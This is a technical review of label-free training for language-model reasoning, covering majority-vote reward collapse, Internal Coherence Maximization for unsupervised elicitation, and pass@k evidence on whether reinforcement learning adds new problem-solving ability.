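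They tried different temperatures, batch sizes, numbers of samples and strengths of the KL penalty for five rewards. Performance eventually fell with nearly every setting. Combining the choices that had helped most only delayed the collapse until about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. This is good evidence that ordinary tuning doesn't solve the problem, although most of it comes from one small model and one data set.

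The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Slow decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy gradually and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
- **Very short answers.** Rewarding the probability of the whole output made the model cut its answers short.
- **Repetition.** Rewards based on average entropy or average log-probability per token led the model to pad its answers with repeated, predictable text.

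The last two failures are the length problems described in the previous section. A majority vote is less prone to both because it counts only final answers.

Some models train on majority votes for longer than others before they collapse. He and colleagues define a model's collapse step as the point in this training at which fewer than 1% of its rewards match those that the correct answers would have given. By then, nearly all the samples agree on wrong answers. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from RLVR. The collapse step predicted those gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running RLVR on all seven models.

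Finding the collapse step requires correct answers, although He et al. state that it does not. They define the step by the agreement between two kinds of reward, which nobody can compute without correct answers. A label-free version would need some other sign of collapse. Seven models are also too few to establish a general rule.

### Few problems or many

He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but consistently collapsed on 512 or more. When they repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. This suggests that sharpening each problem towards its first majority answer doesn't fully explain collapse, since that should make collapse worst on small data sets, where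 each problem comes up most often.

At these settings, the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. Training once on its own votes for a problem can't have driven the model to a fixed answer on it, so the damage in the largest set must have come mostly from training on other problems.

He et al. suggest that training on a small set causes only local overfitting, in which the model becomes certain about a few questions without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice as large. This may be why majority-vote training works well at test time, when the data set is a small benchmark. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was stable and also improved accuracy on AIME 2024.

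Training on one problem can also help with another. He and colleagues repeated their single-problem experiment, described earlier, with six problems on which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong. Each of the six trained copies became more confident in its wrong answer to the problem it was trained on, but also learned to solve two other problems that the model had previously got wrong.

The model had already gone from wrong to right answers on the same two test problems in the earlier experiment, when it trained on them directly. Its most probable solutions to them were therefore mostly correct before training, and a general push towards more probable text would be enough to fix its answers. The experiment shows that sharpening carries over between problems, but not that the model learned any mathematics from its errors.

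He et al. found a similar result in a larger test. They selected 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes. After 100 training steps, none of the votes on these problems matched the correct answer, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. Even random rewards can improve some Qwen models, as a later section discusses, so gains like these are weak evidence of what the model learned from the labels.

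### A model that beats its own vote

Zuo and colleagues report that their trained models were more accurate on a single try than the original models were with majority voting. This is the strongest evidence that label-free training does more than sharpen the model's answers to each problem separately. If training only made a model certain of its original majority answer to each problem, its single-try accuracy could never exceed that of the original vote, provided the vote used enough samples to find the true majority.

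A trained model's advantage over its own first votes can be small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first votes were right on 11 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (37%). After training, its single answers were right 40.2% of the time, or on about 12 problems. The comparison is also uneven because the model voted at a temperature of 1.0 during training but was tested at 0.6. The model had trained on the same 30 questions, though without their answers, and a benchmark this small can't show whether a one-problem advantage would hold elsewhere.

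The model may also have seen these questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 14.2% of AIME 2024 problems correctly when given only the first 40% of each problem, compared with 18.3% when given the full problems.

Label-free training doesn't always beat taking a vote among the original model's samples. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to imitate the responses it writes when shown its own consensus answer. On AMC, this raised accuracy under greedy decoding from 67.1% to 76.7%, but the original model reached 83.1% with a vote among 32 samples.

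The accuracy of a finite vote is also an imperfect ceiling. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer wins a 16-sample vote only about 79% of the time. Sharpening can raise this to 100% without changing which answer is most common. On problems where the wrong answer is more common, sharpening has the opposite effect, because the right answer no longer wins the occasional vote by chance. The net result depends on how many problems of each kind a benchmark contains, so a small gain over a vote could arise even if training sharpened the answers to each problem separately. The same caution applies to another finding by Zuo and colleagues, that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's 16-sample vote rose together with its single-try accuracy as they trained it on AMC.

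Zuo and colleagues partly attribute their method's success to what they call "lucky hits". Even when the majority answer is wrong, most wrong answers differ from it and so correctly receive no reward. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards matched those that correct labels would have given.

However, training can push a model toward a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose 11 of 64 samples give a wrong majority answer, 5 give the right answer, and the other 48 are scattered over different errors. Those 48 correctly get no reward, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But GRPO gives each of the 11 wrong majority samples a score of about +2.2, and every other sample, including the 5 correct ones, a score of about −0.46. The update therefore favors the wrong answer over the right one. Lucky hits like those 48 may limit the damage from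 bad labels, but they can't turn a wrong majority into a right one on the same problem.

### How transfer could change a majority

Training on other problems could help the right answer overtake a more common wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to problem A 60% of the time. On problem B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time. Training on B alone would usually reinforce the wrong answer. But if both problems need the same technique, rewarding correct solutions to A could make the model use that technique more often on B as well. Once the right answer to B becomes more common than the wrong one, majority voting on B begins to reinforce the right answer. The theorem by He and colleagues assumes a stable majority, so it doesn't cover this case.

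There is good evidence that some of the gains transfer to other problems. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each benchmark and found substantial improvements on the others. *Label-free steering* (2026) applied test-time reinforcement learning to MATH-500 but trained only bias vectors, constants added inside the network, and then tested the result on 4,500 other MATH problems. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Memorised answers to the training questions can't account for gains on such a large separate set.

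The improvement that transfers may not be in mathematical technique, though. In Karan and Du's tests, lowering the temperature produced a large gain on MATH-500 without any training. A model that learns to choose unlikely tokens less often, or to finish its answers, would improve across problems.

Results by difficulty suggest that part of the gain came from the model finishing its answers. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately, with responses limited to 3,072 tokens.

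| | Accuracy before → after | Average tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 25.9% → 71.2% | 2,339 → 624 |
| Level 3 | 36.3% → 76.3% | 2,121 → 672 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 22.3% → 39.2% | 1,751 → 985 |

The original model wrote its longest responses to the easiest problems and got most of them wrong, probably because many responses rambled until they reached the length limit. Training shortened responses and raised accuracy the most on the easy problems. This looks more like learning to use existing skills than learning new mathematics. It could also explain some of the trained model's advantage over the original model's vote, because a response without a final answer can't contribute a useful vote.

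### How the same coupling causes collapse

Problems influence one another because they share the model's parameters. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, argues that this coupling explains why collapse depends on the number of problems. In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. The model's preference on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λ × v

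where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ sets how strongly the shared part affects each problem. In a language model, v could stand for a preferred number or a habit of formatting. The probability of answering plus is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z_i)). With votes among three samples, the average push that a problem receives from its own votes is

F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

This is positive if the model leans towards plus and negative if it leans towards minus. The preference then changes at the rate

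(η/N) × F(z_i) + η × λ² × (average of F over all problems)

where η is the step size. The first term is ordinary sharpening, and it shrinks as N grows because each problem comes up less often. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which collects pushes from every problem and doesn't slow down.

If half the problems lean each way, their pushes on the shared parameter v cancel. A little random noise might then move every problem slightly towards plus. As long as p lies between 0.21 and 0.79, this strengthens the push from problems that lean towards plus and weakens the push from those that lean towards minus, so v moves further towards plus and the imbalance grows. Outside that range, the imbalance shrinks. Individual problems therefore keep their separate answers if they become confident soon enough. With more problems this takes longer, and the shared push can move them all to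 the same answer first.

Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × log(F*/F₀))

F₀ is the size of the push at the start of training, and F* is its largest value, about 0.096. The constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and problems that start at 62% confidence, F₀ is about 0.058 and the formula gives a threshold of just over 500 problems, compared with 536 in the simulations. Above the threshold, the majority-vote reward rose to almost 1 and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. The threshold is close to the one He and colleagues found only by coincidence, since λ was a free choice. But the theory predicts the same pattern, including their finding that less certain base models collapse sooner.

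Coupling between problems can also stabilise training. If sharpening the model's answer to one problem makes it more confident in its existing, different answers to others, all the problems leave the unstable range sooner. When this effect is strong enough in Ding's model, training does not collapse, however many problems there are. Coupling can ruin training when it instead pushes all problems towards one answer.

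Ding tested the idea by training a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary network collapsed more often as the number of training problems grew. A second version also ran the network with the two halves swapped and subtracted that output from the original, which cancels any push towards the same answer on every input. This version never collapsed until a shared push was added back, which is strong evidence that the shared push causes collapse in this network.

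Predicting collapse was harder. The best forecasts from measurements before training were right 71% of the time, no more often than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been almost perfectly safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried rewarding the network for answering plus and minus equally often overall. This stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another rule unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, where many kinds of shared habit could play the role of v.

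## Can a model label its own training data?

A majority vote compares answers to the same question, so it can't catch an error that the model makes most of the time on that question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that instead uses how well the answers to different questions fit together. The model reads a claim, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, and labels it true or false without writing out any reasoning. ICM searches for a set of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the others, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

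### The score

ICM gives a labelled data set D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the "mutual predictability" of the labels. To compute it, the program takes each claim in turn, puts all the other claims and their labels into the prompt as examples, and records the log-probability the model assigns to that claim's label. P(D) is the sum of these log-probabilities.

I(D) counts contradictions. Two solutions to the same problem with different final answers can't both be true, and neither can "response A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without this term, the search can give every claim the same label, because a language model that has seen a hundred examples marked "true" will predict "true" for almost anything. People have to supply the rules about contradictions, so the method uses some human knowledge of the task even when it uses no labels.

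### The search

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM uses a version of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result but does so less often as the search goes on.

1. Choose eight claims and label them at random.
2. Pick another claim, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that have a logical link to a labelled one. The search can also return to a claim it has already labelled.
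3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable with the current examples in the prompt.
4. If two claims now contradict each other, try every consistent pair of labels for them, and adopt the best pair if it raises U.
5. Keep the result if U is higher than before step 2. If U has fallen by Δ, keep the result with probability e^(−Δ/T), and otherwise go back to the old labels.
6. Lower the temperature T and return to step 2.

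T starts at 10 and equals 10 / (1 + 0.99 × log n) at step n. With the usual α = 50, a new label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points if it leaves the other labels' probabilities unchanged. The search would accept it 59% of the time at the first step but less than 2% after 1,000 steps. Late in the search, a new label usually has to make the others more predictable to be accepted. Wen and colleagues lower α to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

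This example uses invented probabilities. Claim A is "7 × 8 = 56", claim B is "7 × 8 = 54" and claim C is "9 × 6 = 54". The search has already labelled B and C true, which is wrong for B, and its score is −54.3. It now picks A, and the model gives "true" a higher probability than "false". A and B contradict each other, so the search compares alternative labels.

| Labels of A, B, C | Probability of each label given the other two | U |
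|---|---|---|
| true, true, true (contradiction) | 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 | −76.8 |
| true, false, true | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | −36.1 |
| false, true, true | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | −131.6 |
| false, false, true | 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 | −158.5 |

The second row has the highest score, so the search labels A true and changes B to false. It keeps both changes because the score has risen from −54.3 to −36.1.

The contradiction in the first row lowers U by only 2 points (the formula counts each pair twice). At α = 50, a fall of no more than 4% in the probability of one label would have the same effect. This small penalty may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, and why they added step 4.

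The method can't handle long texts because all the labelled claims must fit into one prompt. A second version replaces the prompt with fine-tuning. The model first labels everything without examples. The program then splits the data into several parts, or folds, keeping logically linked claims together. For each fold, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other folds and uses that copy to relabel the fold. Where labels contradict each other, the program keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the rest to match. It repeats the relabelling for several rounds. With ten folds, a round takes about ten training runs, whereas leaving out one label at a time would take a run for every label.

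### Results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base models with three tasks. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model judged proposed solutions. For TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it judged possible answers. For Alpaca, a set of user requests, it judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B model for the others, with 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per task. The table shows accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

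| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

When asked without examples, the base models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an earlier label-free method that looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true from false, scored 67%, 63% and 53%.

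ICM's lead over human labels on Alpaca needs careful interpretation. One person labeled each training example, while each test label was a majority vote among four people, so the model trained on human labels learned from noisier labels than those used to grade it.

Wen and colleagues also looked for a task on which models outperform people, and chose guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators got about 60% right on 100 test pairs. ICM reached 80%, the same accuracy as with correct labels.

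The largest experiment trained a chat assistant. ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons between responses, and a model trained on those labels then labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. Wen and colleagues used the full set to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. It scored 75.0% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels for the same data. They then trained two assistants from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the other, but the judge was the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer, beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time.

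The advantage did not hold for a stronger model. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 comparisons, the reward model trained on human labels was better on average than the one trained on ICM labels. The difference was clearest in two hard categories of RewardBench, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

### Which part does the work?

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tests which components of ICM matter. Giving the model a few examples with random labels alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within a point of the score with correct labels. Much of the gap apparently arose because the prompt didn't make the task clear without examples, which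 also makes prompting without examples a weak baseline.

They then combined two simple steps: the model labels some claims, which become the examples for the next round, and a program removes contradictions between rounds. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. The method never computes mutual predictability, although it may raise it indirectly, since the model chooses each new label to fit the existing ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter who was also replicating the work likewise thought that consistency mattered more, along with words such as "truthfulness" in the task description.

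Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. A user without correct labels could not tell when to stop the search. The search is also slow because every step recomputes the probability of every existing label. It takes at least 33,000 runs of the model for 256 examples, and a hundred times as many runs for ten times as many examples.

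They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked information about the correct labels. Its consistency rule said that two answers to the same question must get the same label if their correct labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. For one question about European cities, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg were all wrong answers, so the rule forced the model to accept all four or reject all four. A model that recognised one wrong answer could then label the other three correctly. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not strictly a label-free result. The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca don't have this problem.

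On those two tasks, the gains show that the base model had information that plain prompting didn't bring out. This evidence differs from the pass@k curves in earlier sections. Pass@k is useless for true-or-false questions, because a few random guesses will include both labels. On these tasks, the model had to pick the right label without being given any correct ones. But judging a solution is easier than writing one, so success here doesn't show that the model can solve the problems.

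What a model can gain from its own labels also seems limited. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 points, but their label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to near chance. They attribute this to larger training runs teaching the model something new as well as eliciting what it has already learned. They did not test ICM at the larger size.

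### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues, whose theory came up earlier, try to explain why methods like this work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where each answer's probability depends on its question and on the earlier questions and answers. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. It is also, with the sign reversed, the number of bits needed to write the answers down in an efficient code based on the model. A set of answers with a joint probability of 1/8 takes three bits. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description.

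The most coherent set of answers doesn't always contain the most popular answer to each question. In an example from the paper, people choose a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. Thirty percent choose mayonnaise for both, and the other 70% are split evenly over the four combinations of two other sauces, 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is the least popular of the three sauces for either food, but mayonnaise for both is the most probable pair.

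Qiu and colleagues study sampling sets of answers in proportion to 2^(βχ), the joint probability raised to the power β. This is a power distribution over sets of answers, and with only one question it reduces to the power distribution over single texts, with β in place of α. They mention Karan and Du's sampler as a related method but don't derive this link.

Other methods fit the theory more or less closely:

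- **Gibbs sampling** picks one question at random and resamples its answer given all the others, over and over. Qiu and colleagues prove that this eventually follows the distribution above.
- **Bootstrapping** answers the questions in order, each time using the earlier answers as examples. It matches the target exactly at β = 1 and drifts away as β grows, for the same reason that low-temperature sampling differs from the power distribution.
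- **ICM** predicts each label from all the others, not just from the earlier ones, so it maximises a related but different score.
- **Debate** has two copies of a model argue for opposite sides, each replying to the other. Qiu and colleagues treat it as Gibbs sampling with two questions.

The claim about debate holds if the two sides take turns. But in the paper's written procedure, both sides reply at the same time to each other's previous argument, and the proof doesn't apply. Suppose each side nearly always copies the other's last answer. If they start with "yes" and "no", replying at the same time makes them swap answers, while taking turns brings them into agreement.

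As noted earlier, the theory's guarantee on accuracy requires some correct labels. If a learner has N of them and balances fitting them against keeping its answers coherent, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 1.44 + 2 × (bits needed to describe all the correct answers)

The guarantee is stronger when the model gives the correct labels a higher probability, but it is weak for datasets of realistic size. For example, with N = 2,560 claims and δ = 0.05, if the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 given the earlier correct labels, the guaranteed accuracy is only 22%, which is worse than guessing.

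The definition also assumes that question order does not affect the joint probability, which is only roughly true of examples in a prompt. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof concerns a worst-case bound and does not show that coherence beats other methods in practice.

Another experiment applied Gibbs sampling to GSM8K. This time the model, the small instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to produce the answers itself. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy on the 100 questions in each run rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model under a different set-up, so the method may only have recovered performance that the initial prompt had lost.

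### Coherent but wrong

The score does not directly measure whether labels are true. If a model can predict one set of labels easily, it may also predict the opposite set easily, since swapping every "true" and "false" preserves the pattern. The meanings of the two words therefore have to make the correct set easier to predict. They seem to do so for TruthfulQA, because ICM's accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues made all of its initial labels wrong.

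The method can also find a pattern unrelated to the one the researchers want. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. They describe such concepts as not "salient" to the model, meaning that it doesn't connect them with the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that people still need to supply a task description or a set of principles, because the method gives them little control over what the model learns.

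Moral questions are a good example of this difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to them because correct labels are hard to agree on. The LessWrong commenter quoted earlier tried a set of everyday dilemmas and asked the model to explain its labels. The model had divided the choices coherently, but into restraint and self-care versus duty and risk-taking rather than right versus wrong.

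Qiu and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a false system of beliefs is usually less coherent than the truth, because it clashes with something in the pretraining data. They have some evidence from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. When it scored each solution to hard mathematics problems alone, it gave higher probabilities to deceptive solutions than to honest ones. The honest solutions scored higher once the score measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another. However, the deceptive solutions came from a model that the researchers had told to deceive. The reply also depends on the truth being more coherent than the model's typical answers, and they accept that the method can settle on a falsehood when it isn't.

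Another of their experiments shows that favoring coherence can have an unhelpful effect. They ran Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on twelve science questions and four emotional ones. After 2,048 rounds, the science answers had taken on the emotional style, and one described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". They chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more systematically. They used bootstrapped prompting as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, alongside CCS and other methods that read a model's activations. When they added a character to the GSM8K prompts who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered scores by less than 5 points,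 and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually accurate, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The same methods did well when the prompt asked for political leaning, so they were finding the more salient feature regardless of the question.

Realistic data caused other failures. In one test, the methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. None of the label-free methods ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics claims with political opinions that have no correct label. The methods assigned labels to the opinions with about as much confidence as they did to the mathematics claims.

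## Does the base model already solve what the trained model solves?

Label-free methods can only draw on what is already in the base model, while RLVR also learns from correct answers. If RLVR still doesn't help a model solve any new problems, the correct answers may have done little more than help select among solutions the base model could already produce. A label-free method could then, in principle, do the same. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k tries. A trained model usually beats its base model when each gets one try. If the base model catches up when both get hundreds of tries, many researchers infer that training made existing solutions more frequent but added no new ones.

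### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models. Another group had trained these models with GRPO on questions from GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues also included two trained models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They drew 128 samples per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva (a set with many physics problems), and 1,024 on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. On a set of olympiad problems, they drew 128 samples per problem from the Qwen models and 1,024 from Llama. The prompts contained no worked examples.

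The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but lost that lead at larger k. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, although those starting models already had training beyond pretraining.

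In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the resulting models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The table shows results for three of the algorithms, with GRPO at three points in training.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
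|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's summary, which states that base models are consistently ahead at large k. In the main comparison of algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, and three of the six did on Omni-MATH. The differences amount to a few problems. The clear drop in pass@256 came with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems rose by 3 points, while its pass@256 fell by more than 4.

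Trained models also produce less varied text, which lowers pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so sampling at too low a temperature explains only part of the gap.

### The same problems, or just as many?

A crossing shows that the trained model lost more problems than it gained, but not that it gained none. Checking whether it gained any requires comparing the lists of solved problems, which Yue and colleagues published for two benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved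 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

They also asked whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they drew 16 solutions from each model and measured each solution's perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a low value means the text is easy for the model to predict. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the base model's own range.

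This test used only two problems, and it can miss a new idea even with more. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on five tokens that are each 100 times less probable under the base model than its usual choices. The base model would then write the solution 10 billion times less often, but the solution's perplexity would rise by less than 5%.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, provides a more informative contrast. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's over the whole range of k. Large-k sampling therefore doesn't automatically favor base models, and it can show an improvement when the training data contain solutions from outside the base model.

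### How training loses rare solutions

The loss at large k is unexpected in theory because, as shown earlier, the ideal solution to the reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty raises the probability of every correct text, however rare. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to the small number of samples in actual training. If the base model solves a problem on 1% of tries, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer for GRPO to learn from. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the parameters that all problems share, so the rare solution can disappear before training has rewarded it often enough to keep it.

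Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, using three random seeds. The trained models lost problems that the base model solved on between about 0.2% and 10% of tries. The lower bound corresponds to a 40% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries (pass@256). Zhou sorted the problems with one set of samples and measured the base model's pass@256 with another. If the samples had been the same, the base model would have automatically scored 100% on problems chosen because it had solved them at least once.

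A modified version of GRPO held the trained model close to the base model on any problem where eight base samples had all failed. It kept more of the rare solutions than ordinary GRPO and had a higher pass@1, as the explanation predicts.

### Twenty-nine problems from GSM8K

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) included a small sampling test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a study of what changes inside a model during training. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning but right afterward. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

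The base model usually needed only a few samples to solve these problems. Its average pass@1 on the 29 problems was 23.5%, rising to 60% at pass@4 and 91% at pass@16. For such problems, "newly solved" mostly means that the greedy answer happened to be wrong and training made the model more reliable. GSM8K is also easy by current standards, so the result provides little evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability. Even for similar problems, 29 successes out of 29 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with the base model failing to solve up to 10% of them in 64 samples.

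Du and colleagues also found that much longer training improved more than formatting. Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, seemed to stop improving after several hundred steps only because the learning rate had decayed. They continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Counting correct answers in any format, accuracy was 40.8% after this training, compared with 30.0% for the original model. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

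The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If so, the gain is 13 problems and could partly be chance. The gain is also in single-try accuracy, so without pass@k for the longer-trained model, we can't tell whether it solved new problems or more often solved ones it could already sometimes solve.

### Getting there by guessing

With enough tries, a model can pass by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 tries. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so 16 random guesses have a 99% chance of including the right one.

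On AIME 2024, the random program would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems on average, as many as the trained model in Yue and colleagues' list and four fewer than the base model. Language models don't guess this evenly, and their wrong answers tend to cluster, so most of their successes may not be luck. But a count of 19 or 23 proves little by itself.

Guessing can also make the curves cross. Suppose neither model can solve a certain AIME problem. The base model picks a random number in 20% of its samples and otherwise repeats one wrong answer, while the trained model picks a random number in only 2%. After 1,024 tries, the base model has a 19% chance of having guessed the right answer and the trained model a 2% chance. The base model appears to be able to solve more problems, but only because it guesses more often.

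In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model, on automatically generated probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. The model reached a pass@k of 100% by 8,192 samples, but blind guessing among 30 values would have a 95% chance of solving any one problem within 89 tries.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the result. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the AIME questions without any reasoning and removed those it sometimes got right, which left 18 of 30. The curves looked much the same on those 18. Programming problems are a better test because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests, and the base model overtook the trained one on those too. This is good evidence that guessing isn't the whole explanation, though unit tests can also accept faulty programs.

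Some researchers use a smaller k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, because larger ones reward repeated guessing. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at 8 and treats pass@8 as a measure of expanded reasoning capability. This overstates what pass@8 shows, because eight samples will usually miss a solution that the base model finds on 1% of its tries. Even at k = 8, random guessing passes about 90% of four-option multiple-choice questions.

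### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One AIME 2024 problem asks for the probability that a randomly colored octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The number of colorings that work for zero to four blue corners is 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22, respectively. Qwen2.5-32B got 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46. Three of its counts were wrong, but both lists add up to 115, so its final answer was correct.

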